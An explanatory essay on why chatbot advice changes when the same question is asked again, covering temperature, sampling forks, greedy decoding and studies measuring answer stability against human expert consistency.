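# How AI Advice Can Be Made to Stay the Same When the Question Is Asked Again

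## What would it mean for an AI adviser to stand by one answer?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that continue text. People ask these chatbots for advice, such as whether to see a doctor, sign a lease or repay a loan early. The model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get the answer "repay the loan" one time and "keep the savings" the next. Engineers can reduce this variation in several ways, from turning off the randomness to reusing a stored answer, and these methods differ a good deal in what they keep the same.

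Resampling means sending the same request to the same model again and getting a new answer. In *Demystifying the oracle*, Tufino (2026) describes a classroom exercise that lets physics students do this with a game of "20 Questions", shortened to ten questions. The instructions tell the model that it is thinking of an object, but they don't name one, and the program doesn't store one. In one session with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player established that the object was man-made, asked "Is it relatively small?", got a "yes" and eventually arrived at a lamp. The player then went back to the question about size and asked it repeatedly, keeping the earlier conversation unchanged. The model answered "yes" 14 times and "no" twice. Continuing from one of the "no" answers, the player arrived at a car.

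### From a random draw to a recommendation

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary, given all the text so far. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z*ᵢ, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

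where *T* is the temperature, the setting that makes the choice more or less random. The exponential makes every term positive and the division makes the probabilities add up to one. Only the gaps between scores matter: the odds of one token against another are *e* raised to the gap divided by *T*, so halving the temperature squares the odds.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through this in *The Token Not Taken* for a customer-support program with four possible next steps, each simplified to a single token.

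| Next step | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| Ask for clarification | 1.0 | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

The ranking is the same in every column, but the chance of drawing something other than the top-ranked option rises from 13% to 36% to 55%. At a temperature of zero the formula would divide by zero, so software normally takes the most likely token at every step (greedy decoding). This removes the random draw but not every source of variation.

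After each draw the program appends the chosen token to the text and computes the next scores from the longer text, so every later score depends partly on the early draws. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) describe a model that is asked for the British head of state. It names Queen Elizabeth if it first happens to write that the current year is 2021, and King Charles if it writes 2024. By the time the model reaches the name, the name is nearly certain, so someone who looked only at the last few tokens would think the model was sure of its answer.

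To find such points, the researchers took one finished answer and went through it token by token. At each token, they substituted the plausible alternatives, had the model complete the text many times, and tallied the final answers. For one trivia question put to GPT-3.5, the correct name was the most common answer until the 34th token, where nearly all the completions switched to a wrong one.

Forks like this seem to be rare. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) sampled up to 1,000 completions per token and found that the distribution of final answers stayed flat or drifted slowly at almost every token, with sharp changes at a few. Much of the variation in smaller samples was sampling noise. They used two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so open-ended advice remains untested. If the pattern carries over, most word choices in an answer about a loan don't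 change the recommendation, but a few determine it. One of those few might be whether the answer opens with the interest saved or with the risk of losing one's job.

### Is there an opinion before the question?

A person playing "20 Questions" picks an object and remembers it. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) argue that a chatbot doesn't choose an object in advance. It generates each reply to fit the previous ones, and many objects remain possible throughout. As evidence, they note that if you ask the chatbot to reveal the object and then regenerate that last reply, it will sometimes name a different object that also fits the earlier replies. Tufino took the idea for the exercise from this paper.

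Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives a stricter version of the argument. A model is told to choose a number from one to ten secretly and reply only "DONE". This is repeated many times at temperature zero, with sampling switched on only for the last question, which asks for the number. Every run has the same text up to that question and therefore the same internal state, so no run can have contained its own secret choice. Any difference between the numbers arises when the model samples its final answer. Shkolnikov calls the mistake of reading the later report as evidence of an earlier choice "deferred commitment". The phrase also describes the condition behind the mistake, since the model commits to a number only when it answers.

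In the accompanying experiment, two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly. Their later answers were spread across the ten. When the text already contained a choice ("Your secret choice for this game is index 8"), the models put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it, so they could keep to a choice once the text stated one. This is a single-author preprint on two models, but the core of its argument is logical and does not depend on the experimental results.

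Some evidence seems to point the other way. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained simple classifiers, or probes, to predict five small models' final yes-or-no answers from their internal activations just before the models began writing out their reasoning. The probes predicted well, ranking a random "yes" case above a random "no" case more than 90% of the time on most tasks. On logical deduction, where written reasoning helped the models most, the figure was between 69% and 88%. Pushing the activations along the direction that a probe had found often flipped the answer, which suggests that the direction helps determine the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) treats it as established that models encode answers before they write out their reasoning.

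In other measurements, models settled on an answer later. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, tracked the balance between "yes" and "no" in a small Qwen model doing simple arithmetic, which settled on average 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict became visible. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), the preferred action switched 6.0 times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning.

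These results are compatible with deferred commitment. Until the first token is drawn, two resamples of the same request have identical tokens and therefore identical activations, apart from small numerical differences between servers. Nothing inside the model at that point distinguishes the run that will end in "repay" from the run that will end in "keep", so the probes of Cox and colleagues can distinguish between questions but not between runs of the same question.

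Before it answers, a model has a leaning, which is a set of probabilities over possible answers. If the leaning is 99 to 1, the model will almost always give the same answer, so it hardly matters whether we call the leaning an opinion. Tufino notes that students asked why models still agree with themselves on textbook physics problems, and answers that the rules of the problem leave few acceptable continuations, while "Is it small?", asked about an object nobody has chosen, leaves many. Advice on a closely balanced personal decision is probably nearer to the second case. There the model has a 70-to-30 leaning and no opinion, and each user receives one random draw from that leaning, written as a confident paragraph.

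### The considered opinion

A patient who asks a doctor whether to have an operation, or a client who asks a lawyer whether to settle, expects one considered opinion. The professional weighs the facts and considers the alternative before rejecting it, and the client normally hears only the conclusion. She records her recommendation in the notes or in a letter, and the next consultation starts from that record. She is also accountable for her advice. The client can ask her to justify it, a colleague can check the reasoning, and a court or professional body may examine it. If a lawyer advises a client in March to settle and in April to fight the case, she is expected to explain the change.

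A doctor can stand by her advice without being deterministic. In a close case she might have decided differently after a bad night, and another competent doctor might read the same notes differently. Her advice holds because she wrote down her decision and will answer for it. Determinism doesn't supply any of this. Computers take their "random" draws from an algorithm whose entire output follows from a starting number, the seed, and Hydari and Iqbal show that a sampled answer repeats token for token if the seed and all other conditions are the same. A program that chose its advice about the loan by tossing a seeded coin could therefore give the same advice every time, but nobody would call that advice considered.

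Keeping a record is the easiest of the professional's three habits for software to copy. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) shows why a chatbot needs one. Standard chat interfaces discard a model's hidden reasoning between turns, so anything it decided only there is lost by the next message. Baldelli and colleagues prove that a chatbot working only from the visible conversation cannot guarantee replies that fit one fixed secret while the conversation leaves more than one secret possible. If two possible secrets require different replies to a question, the chatbot sees the same text whichever secret is the "true" one. Its probabilities over replies are therefore the same in both cases and cannot match both required replies. In one of their test cases, a chatbot plays a patient for a medical student to diagnose, and without a private memory the patient has no particular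 disease. They report that a private working memory, which the program updates and feeds back to the model at each turn, restores consistency.

An adviser doesn't have to keep its opinion secret, which makes consistency easier. Once the model states an opinion, it stays in the conversation and strongly influences later answers. When Shkolnikov let sampling pick an option and left the result in the text, the model's later preference followed it in about 99% of cases. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, found an influence even between different questions. Across 22 open models, changing a single earlier "yes" to "no" shifted the answer to a related question about the same subject, although nothing in the conversation asked for consistency. But Armstrong had planted those earlier answers, and a model that agrees with whatever appears in its previous turn is being consistent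 without having deliberated. The effect also ends with the conversation, so someone who starts a new one gets a newly sampled answer.

Answerability is harder to copy. A model can give reasons for its advice, but in Shkolnikov's experiment the explanations matched whichever option sampling had selected, so a fluent reason is poor evidence that the reason produced the choice. No court can discipline a program, so if anyone answers for the advice, it will be the company that offers the service or the professional who passes the advice on.

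### Four demands

"Stand by your answer" can mean at least four things, and they ask progressively more of an adviser.

The least an adviser could do to stand by one answer is to return the same words whenever it gets the same request. Developers have good reasons to want this, such as being able to replay a failure. For a single fixed request, it is stricter than requiring the same recommendation, because identical text always contains the same recommendation. But it is still a weak requirement for an adviser, since a recording could meet it and it guarantees nothing about any other request.

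The next possible meaning is an identical recommendation, where the adviser tells the user to do the same thing each time but the wording may vary. Hydari and Iqbal distinguish variation in surface form from variation in action. The amount of text that differs between two answers doesn't show which kind of variation has occurred. Two answers about the loan may have hardly a sentence in common and both recommend repaying it, while two others may differ only by the word "not" and recommend opposite actions.

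A user can reasonably expect the same recommendation when a question is reworded, not only when it is repeated exactly. "Should I repay the loan early?" and "Would it be a mistake to let the loan run?" concern the same decision, but the model processes them as different strings of tokens, each with its own scores. A method that makes the model repeat its answer to each question perfectly can therefore still leave it recommending early repayment every time it gets the first question and advising against it every time it gets the second.

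The most demanding version requires the adviser to give the same recommendation over time unless there is a reason to change it. Next month, in a new conversation, the advice should still be to repay the loan, even though the provider may have replaced the model. A new random draw or a busier server is not a reason to change it. The standard also requires the advice to change if the user has lost her job or somebody has found a mistake in the original reasoning.

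Advice can meet all four and still be bad. In one of Zhang and colleagues' arithmetic tasks, the model settled early and firmly on the wrong verdict in eight runs. A recommendation deserves reliance only if it is right, or at least well founded, and repetition cannot establish that.

### Two measures

Two numbers describe how well a recommendation repeats. Stability is the share of repeated answers that give the most frequent recommendation. Repeat agreement is the probability that two independent answers to the same request give the same recommendation. If recommendation *k* has the share *p*ₖ, then both answers give *k* with probability *p*ₖ², and adding up over all the recommendations gives

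$$\text{repeat agreement} = \sum_k p_k^2$$

Suppose 14 of 20 answers to the loan question recommend repaying and six recommend keeping the savings. Stability is 14/20, or 0.70, and repeat agreement is 0.70² + 0.30² = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. A couple who each ask the question separately have a 42% chance of getting opposite advice, and someone who asks three times has only a 37% chance of getting the same advice every time. With two possible recommendations, repeat agreement cannot fall below 0.50, the value for an even split, so 0.58 is much closer to the minimum than a reader might assume from "70% stable".

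When there are more than two recommendations, repeat agreement can change while stability stays the same. If the six dissenting answers split evenly between keeping the savings and refinancing the loan, stability stays at 0.70 but repeat agreement falls to 0.535, because those six answers no longer all match each other. Tufino's 14 "yes" and two "no" answers give a stability of 0.875 and a repeat agreement of 0.78.

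Twenty answers are also too few to establish that repaying is the majority answer when 14 of them favor it, because the usual 95% interval for the true share runs from about 48% to 85%. Both measures depend on the temperature as much as on the model. If a single token decided the answer and split 70 to 30 at a temperature of 1, the softmax formula would make the split about 84 to 16 at 0.5 and 60 to 40 at 2, even though the model's scores for the two options had not changed.

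## How often does asking again change the advice?

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models each of 500 legal questions 20 times and counted how often a model's answer switched sides. They took the questions from decisions of the US federal courts of appeals, which typically hear cases in panels of three judges, and kept only cases in which one judge dissented.

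Another model, OpenAI's o1, condensed each case into five paragraphs, three on the facts and one on each party's best arguments. The researchers told it to argue both sides with equal strength, change the names and give no hint of the court's ruling. The tested models then had to say which party should win. The researchers set the temperature to zero and chose every other available setting to reduce randomness, including a fixed seed for GPT-4o. They called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers did not all favor the same party.

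| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Share of the 500 | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 53 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 215 | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 252 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

All three models date from 2024 and their makers have since replaced them, so these percentages describe an earlier generation.

The 43% for GPT-4o is the share of questions on which its answers conflicted at least once, not the share of the time it gave opposite advice. A disproportionate number of the unstable questions for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had stability just under 100%, as when 19 of 20 answers favor the same party. Two people who each asked such a question would get conflicting advice about one time in ten. The share of unstable questions also depends on how many times the researchers ask each one. If 5% of a model's answers go the other way, 20 calls will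 reveal a conflict 64% of the time, but five calls will do so only 23% of the time. The studies below repeat their questions between three and ten times, so their counts of changed answers are not directly comparable with these figures or with one another.

The three models were mostly unstable on different questions, even though the judges had split on every case. Across the 500 questions, the correlation between two models' stability was only 0.12 to 0.18. All three were unstable on 24 questions, compared with about 12 expected by chance. Whether a question is closely balanced for a model therefore seems to depend more on that model's leaning than on the law, and a user can't easily tell from the question whether her model's answer will change.

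A person who asks once can't easily tell from the answer that asking again might reverse it. A legal expert read pairs of answers in which one model had reached opposite conclusions on the same question, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers weighed the arguments or interests differently. For example, all three models gave conflicting answers to a question about free speech in commercial activity, where a restriction must be "no more extensive than is necessary" to serve the state's interest. Some answers upheld the restriction on the ground that it met this standard, and others rejected it on the ground that it didn't. Either conclusion may be defensible on a question that split a court, so changing the answer doesn't by itself show a legal error.

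A low rate of conflict doesn't show good judgment either. Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on almost nine questions in ten, yet it agreed with the court barely more often than it would have by chance. The test was harsh, because the questions were hard by design and o1's summaries left out most of the record.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme also tested o1 on 50 of the questions. Its temperature is fixed at 1, so its answers always involve a random draw, but it gave conflicting answers on only 14 of the 50 (28%, plus or minus 12 points). That rate is probably lower than GPT-4o's at temperature zero. They could only guess at the reason, and suggested that it might be o1's longer reasoning.

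### Verdicts from newer models

The closest equivalent for current models is a study of regulatory work. In *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic*, Suzuki (2026) asked models whether public documents about blood glucose meters met particular requirements. The model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki tested seven commercial models, each through two routes (for example, GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI and through Microsoft's Azure). Suzuki sent 70 such prompts through each route five times on each of two days.

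Ten of the 14 combinations of model and route changed their verdict on at least one prompt within one day, and two more did so only between days. GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict on 6 prompts through OpenAI and 10 through Azure, and Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 through one route and 10 through the other. The smaller GPT-6 Luna changed its verdict most often, on 18 of 70 prompts through Azure.

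Suzuki also reports the probability that two runs of the same prompt give different verdicts. Repeat agreement is one minus that probability, and it averaged about 0.95 for GPT-6 Astra through OpenAI, 0.92 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.86 for GPT-6 Luna through Azure. Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict in every run on 59 of the 70 prompts, and all its disagreements were on the other 11, where two runs disagreed about half the time.

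Some of these changes were reversals. One requirement called for at least two meters and at least ten measurements per glucose level on each meter. Claude Opus 5.5 answered "Satisfied" in one run, citing studies that used ten meters, and "Not satisfied" in the next, citing different studies in the same document. In the other three runs it answered "Cannot determine".

Smaller differences were far more common than changed verdicts. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its verdict on 11 prompts, quoted evidence from a different place on 23 and changed its wording somewhere on all 70. Comparing the raw text would therefore have flagged every prompt as inconsistent, while comparing only the verdicts would have missed cases where the verdict stayed the same but the evidence for it changed. The changed verdicts matter most to a user who only wants to know what to do, but a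 professional who has to check the advice also needs to know when the evidence changed.

Suzuki has an interest in the result because his company built a competing system, which the same preprint presents. The task also differs from advising a person, which usually leaves more room for judgment than assessing documents with the evidence supplied.

Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild*, studied requests closer to ordinary advice. They picked 270 requests for advice or information about digital security and privacy from a large collection of real chatbot conversations, and put each request to each of five models ten times. The models ran at their default settings, which included web search for the commercial ones. To compare two answers, the researchers used the three commercial models to extract the sentences relevant to a checklist of what a good answer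 should cover. A program then scored how far the sentences from one answer logically supported those from the other. A prompt counted as consistently answered if the average score over all 45 pairs of answers was above 0.5.

By this test, GPT-5.5 answered 97.0% of the prompts consistently, Gemini 3.1 Pro 94.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 92.2%. However, the threshold is lenient. Suppose seven of the ten answers recommend one thing and three the opposite, and the program scores each agreeing pair 1 and each conflicting pair 0. Then 24 of the 45 pairs agree, the average is 0.53 and the prompt passes. Real scores are less clear-cut, but advice with a stability of only 70% could evidently count as consistent.

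Llama 4 Scout, an open model, was the most consistent at 97.4%, but its answers also received the lowest marks for quality. Highly rated answers could still contradict each other. When Claude Opus 4.7 was asked whether HTTPS (the encrypted form of web connection) makes a site safe, its answer in one run was that HTTPS guarantees both encryption and a check on the site's domain. In another run, its answer was that HTTPS guarantees encryption only. Both answers scored nine or more out of ten. Two equally well-rated answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same default file permissions for a Linux computer, but only one also recommended stricter settings for private data. Kim and colleagues class the HTTPS case as a contradiction and the Linux case as a difference in specificity. Neither plainly reverses what the user should do, although someone who got the shorter Linux answer might leave private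 files less protected.

The spread is wider for medical questions. In *ClinSeekAgent* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered two sets of clinical questions five times in each of two modes. All five runs gave the same final set of answers on 29.7% to 74.9% of the questions, depending on the question set and mode. An answer could contain several items, and one added or missing item broke the match, so the lowest figure doesn't mean that the model reversed itself on 70% of the questions.

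Average scores can hide such changes. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*, ran three models five times on 993 exam questions about Scrum, a method for organizing software teams. Overall accuracy hardly varied between runs. But if 20 answers change from right to wrong and another 20 from wrong to right, the score stays the same even though 40 people get different advice.

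### When the advice is a matter of degree

Much advice is a matter of degree. If a financial adviser recommends holding 60% of one's savings in stocks, and 62% when asked again, the advice has barely changed. *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) measured such shifts for 800 households. Asking the same question twice moved the recommended share of stocks by 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the model. Changing only the household's stated tolerance for risk moved it much more, by 10.5 to 16.3 points. Even with an average shift of 4 points, the advice could have changed drastically for a few households.

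In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), a model first wrote its advice as text and then turned the text into numbers, so either step could have caused the variation. To separate the two, the researchers ran the whole procedure five times for each person, and also repeated only the second step on a fixed piece of advice. Repeating the second step alone produced a typical spread (the median standard deviation) of $335 for dollar amounts and 1.6 percentage points for percentages. The full procedure produced a larger spread, and most of the variation came from the newly written advice, which changed in substance as well as phrasing.

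Moral judgments show how much the scale of the answer affects the number of changes counted. In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) gave models cases in which two patients needed the same scarce treatment and one had damaged his own health, for example by smoking. The models rated how responsible that patient was for his behavior, for his illness and for losing the treatment. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, and ran each case in ten separate sessions at a temperature of 1.

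The models' median stability ranged from 63% to 84% across the questions. On a five-point scale, it was 84% for responsibility for the behavior and 68% for responsibility for being denied treatment. This measure counts a change from "yes" to "definitely yes" as a different answer, though few people would call that changing one's mind. The models were playing participants in a psychology study, so their ratings are judgments about a case, not advice.

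### Sampling, arithmetic and search

An answer can change because of random token sampling, small numerical differences inside the server, or new search results. Studies of commercial chatbots usually can't separate these causes, and Suzuki declines to say which of them explains his results. A few experiments have isolated one cause at a time.

In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of random sampling. They ran two small open models on their own hardware, where greedy decoding gave the same output every time, so any variation at higher temperatures had to come from sampling. The models worked through 50 tasks in a simulated medical record system, five times each, and could order tests, request medication or refer patients.

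At a temperature of 0.05, the larger model (Llama 3.1, with eight billion parameters) placed orders in 21 tasks, and its orders differed between runs in 11 of them. None of the differences were in clinical content (the coded item, the recorded value or the dose). At 0.7, it placed orders in 43 tasks, and they differed in all 43. The clinical content changed in 28 of those tasks, and in 26 the model placed an order in some runs but not in others. The smaller model's orders varied too, but never in clinical content. A higher temperature can therefore change the care a program orders as well as its wording, but both models passed fewer than a third of the tasks, so these rates are weak evidence about better systems.

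In 22 of those 43 tasks, every run failed the benchmark, although the orders differed between runs. Someone who reran the test and compared only the scores would have seen no variation in those 22 tasks.

A control test by Suzuki provides the cleanest evidence on numerical differences. He ran the open model Gemma 4 31B at temperature zero on a single machine and sent it several requests at once. Servers normally process such requests together, and which requests are grouped can slightly alter the arithmetic. Without protection against this effect, the text varied on 58 of the 70 prompts and the verdict on five. When he switched on software that makes each result independent of the other requests, all 350 answers were identical. Tiny numerical differences can therefore reverse a verdict even without random sampling, though in this test they usually changed only the text.

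Advice can change when the model is given new search results. Many chatbots now look up web pages or forum posts and add them to the request, so the model may receive different text from two users who type the same question. Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied this in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, using Reddit Answers, a service that searches Reddit and summarizes what it finds. They wrote 10,000 questions based on real posts from 20 communities where people seek advice or support on subjects such as money, health, law and relationships. They submitted the whole set three times, about five hours apart.

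For questions from large communities, two runs found exactly the same posts 41.8% of the time, compared with 24.6% for questions from smaller communities. When the posts for a large-community question were the same, the two answers were almost word for word the same 89.6% of the time. When the posts differed, the answers matched that closely in one of 8,657 pairs. Goyal and colleagues conclude that nearly all the variation comes from the search rather than the writing.

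The study compared the texts of the answers rather than their recommendations, so it doesn't show how often the advice was reversed. Most pairs of answers stayed close in meaning even when their sources differed. The study also suggests that several remedies for unstable advice are limited. Removing randomness from the model, for example, can't keep the answer the same if the search returns different material each time.

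Web search doesn't always make answers less consistent, though. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website with the same model accessed through the programming interface (API) that other software uses, in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*. They asked 401 multiple-choice questions from two standard tests, one on social bias and one on safety, three times under each condition. The percentages are the share of questions on which the three answers did not all agree.

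| Test | API, no search | Website, no search | API, with search | Website, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social bias (BBQ) | 13.1% | 14.7% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| Safety (SafetyBench) | 6.4% | 12.3% | 12.8% | 8.4% |

Search increased disagreement between repeated answers in three of the four comparisons and reduced it in the fourth, which used the safety questions on the website. An answer from the website and one from the API disagreed more often than two from the website or two from the API. Developers usually test a model through the API, so their results may not match what website visitors see. The test questions had fixed options and an answer key, and the results could differ for open-ended advice.

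Advice may also change from one day to the next, which a test run on a single day would miss. In Suzuki's main experiment, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave each prompt the same verdict in all five runs on any one day. But by the second day, one verdict had changed through one of the model's routes and two had changed through the other, although the model's name was the same.

### How often do experts contradict themselves?

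Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall James Shull, a Virginia judge whom the state's supreme court removed from office after he tossed a coin to settle a child custody question. But professionals also contradict themselves without meaning to. In their book *Noise*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein (2021) use the term "occasion noise" for the variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times.

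Fingerprint examiners offer a good comparison because they give categorical verdicts on fixed evidence. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) asked 72 examiners to each re-examine 25 pairs of prints they had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90.1% of their decisions that they didn't. Most of the changed decisions became "inconclusive", so outright reversals were rare.

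Judgments of degree also vary. An earlier article, also called *Noise*, by Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016), reports that when pathologists assessed the severity of the same biopsy results twice, the correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.61, where perfect consistency would give 1. Hosseini and colleagues point to similar instability in studies that asked people to decide who should receive a donated kidney.

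Clients' answers can change too. *Same Person, Different Advice* used two answers about risk from the same people, and its averages imply that somewhat under half of the households changed theirs. An adviser who gave those households exactly the same recommendation both times would have been ignoring what they said.

In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), doctors' ratings varied more than the models' did. Across four scenarios, the median standard deviation was between 0.77 and 1.39 for the doctors and between 0.40 and 0.55 for the models. But the doctors' figures include disagreement between different doctors, so they don't show how often any one doctor would have changed their mind.

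Suzuki measured repeat agreement from about 0.86 upward for current models, which doesn't look unusually poor next to the fingerprint examiners' 90%. The tasks are too different to rank models against examiners, and the comparison leaves out how rarely an expert's inconsistency reaches the client. The examiners judged the same prints twice because researchers arranged it. Ordinarily they would have had their first decision on file, but a new chatbot conversation starts without the earlier answer.

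## Does always choosing the likeliest next word settle the answer?

A model with no record of its last answer could still repeat its advice if it never chose tokens at random. Greedy decoding removes the randomness by taking the highest-scoring token at each step, stopping when that token marks the end of the answer.

In exact arithmetic, this procedure can produce only one answer to a given request. The scores depend only on the model and the text so far, so two runs of the same request compute the same scores and take the same first token. Their texts still match, so they also take the same second token, and so on to the end. If two tokens tie, a fixed rule such as "take the one listed first in the vocabulary" ensures that both runs choose the same one. Everything the model receives must be the same in both runs, including the provider's hidden instructions, today's date and any search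 results.

Real servers can give different answers to the same question even when they always choose the likeliest next word, partly because of small numerical differences. GPT-4o contradicted itself on many legal questions even at temperature zero. Some studies still assume repeatability. *Reliability Under Randomness* (Grover, 2025) tested three open models on 240 arithmetic questions. It ran each sampled setting four times but greedy decoding only once, on the assumption that greedy decoding is deterministic. The paper therefore did not measure the "perfect consistency" it reports for greedy decoding.

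### When the likeliest opening leads to the rarer advice

Suppose greedy decoding always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and a tenant asks whether to sign a lease. The model's answer can start with one of three words. "Yes" has a probability of 0.40 and leads to advice to sign. "Before" has a probability of 0.35 and leads to advice such as "Before you sign anything, get the break clause changed. Don't sign it as it stands." "No" has a probability of 0.25 and also leads to advice not to sign.

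Greedy decoding takes "Yes" because 0.40 is the largest of the three numbers, so every tenant who asks this question gets the advice to sign. But if the model samples at a temperature of 1, 60% of its answers advise against signing. Sampling gives a stability of 0.60 and a repeat agreement of 0.52. Greedy decoding raises both to 1 by always giving the recommendation that appears in only 40% of sampled answers.

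Lowering the temperature moves the advice gradually from one recommendation to the other. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of an opening at a temperature of 1, the softmax formula gives its probability at any other temperature *T* as

$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

For simplicity, assume that each opening leads to the same advice at every temperature.

| Temperature | "Sign" | "Do not sign" |
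|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 46% | 54% |
| 0.25 | 58% | 42% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 21% |
| 0 (greedy) | 100% | 0% |

The majority answer reverses at a temperature of about 0.38. A developer who lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.2 to make the advice steadier would find it only slightly steadier, and most of it would be the opposite of the majority advice at 1.

This can't happen if one opening has more than half of the probability, because the others together can't outweigh it. It happens when the more common recommendation is split among several openings. Cautious advice may be prone to this, since it can begin with a condition, a question or a plain "no", while approval often begins with "yes". The lease figures are invented, so they show only that the reversal is possible, not how often it occurs. The same thing can happen later in an answer, at any of the forks that Bigelow and colleagues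 found there, because greedy decoding always takes the likeliest branch without counting where the others lead.

### Likeliest token, likeliest text, likeliest recommendation

Greedy decoding picks the likeliest token at each step, given the tokens already chosen. The resulting text may not be the likeliest whole text, and neither text necessarily contains the likeliest recommendation. The phrase "the model's most likely answer", which people sometimes use to describe what greedy decoding gives, could therefore mean three different things.

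The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the tokens before it. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, writes this as

$$P(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

A first token can be likely even when every full text that begins with it is unlikely. Suppose the model can justify "Yes" in many ways, and the most likely justification has a probability of 0.30 after "Yes". After "No", the model nearly always gives the same short explanation.

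| Opening | Probability of the opening | Probability of its likeliest continuation | Probability of the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| "Before" | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| "No" | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The likeliest whole text begins with "No", the least likely opening. Greedy decoding discards it at the first step and never looks back.

Searching directly for the likeliest text is impractical. Aboulalaâ puts a typical vocabulary at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, so there are at least 10⁴⁰⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. Approximate searches exist, but even an exact search could return the less common advice. If the model followed "Yes" with one stock paragraph 90% of the time, that text would have a probability of 0.36, more than any text beginning with "Before" or "No" could have, even though 60% of the model's answers would say not to sign.

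To find the likeliest recommendation, one has to add up the probabilities of all the texts that give the same advice. Zhang and colleagues do this for "yes" and "no" verdicts. They list the wordings that count as each answer, compute the probability of every listed wording in full, add up the probabilities for each answer and rescale the totals so that they sum to one:

$$P(a) = \frac{\sum_{y \in W(a)} P(y)}{\sum_{b} \sum_{y \in W(b)} P(y)}$$

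Here *W*(*a*) is the list of wordings for answer *a*. For the lease, the sum is 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60 for "do not sign" and 0.40 for "sign". The result depends on which wordings are listed, and nobody could list all the ways of telling a tenant not to sign. Longer wordings also tend to contribute less, because each additional token multiplies the probability by another number below one. Sampling many answers and counting their recommendations estimates the same totals without a list, which is the idea behind voting.

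Greedy decoding also hides how close the decision was. Zhang and colleagues point out that if you stop a greedy answer halfway and let the model continue greedily, you get the same ending. The rule guarantees this, so it can't show that the model had committed to its answer by the halfway point. Similarly, the tenant who asks 20 times and is told to sign every time would see the same 20 answers if "Yes" had a probability of 0.99. Zhang and colleagues counted a model as committed only when its favored answer had at least about 88% of the probability. Neither recommendation on the lease question comes near that.

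### Is the greedy answer a better answer?

A minority recommendation might be acceptable if the likeliest tokens led to better advice, but their probabilities give little reason to expect that. A language model learns which continuations are typical of its training text, and Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability means "typical, not correct". "Yes" may be the likeliest opening because answers to such questions often begin that way, not because of anything in this particular lease.

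In Grover's arithmetic test, Mixtral, the most accurate of the three models, got 30.4% of the questions right with greedy decoding and 30.3% at a temperature of 1. A small Qwen model got 11.7% and 12.1%. Only OLMoE, which had no training in following instructions, did noticeably better with greedy decoding, at 5.8% against 3.8%. Removing the randomness therefore made little difference to accuracy for the two models that resemble chatbots. If Mixtral's greedy answers do repeat, a user who asks these questions again will get the same wrong answer to about 70% of them. The models were small and the scores very low, so the result may not carry over to current systems.

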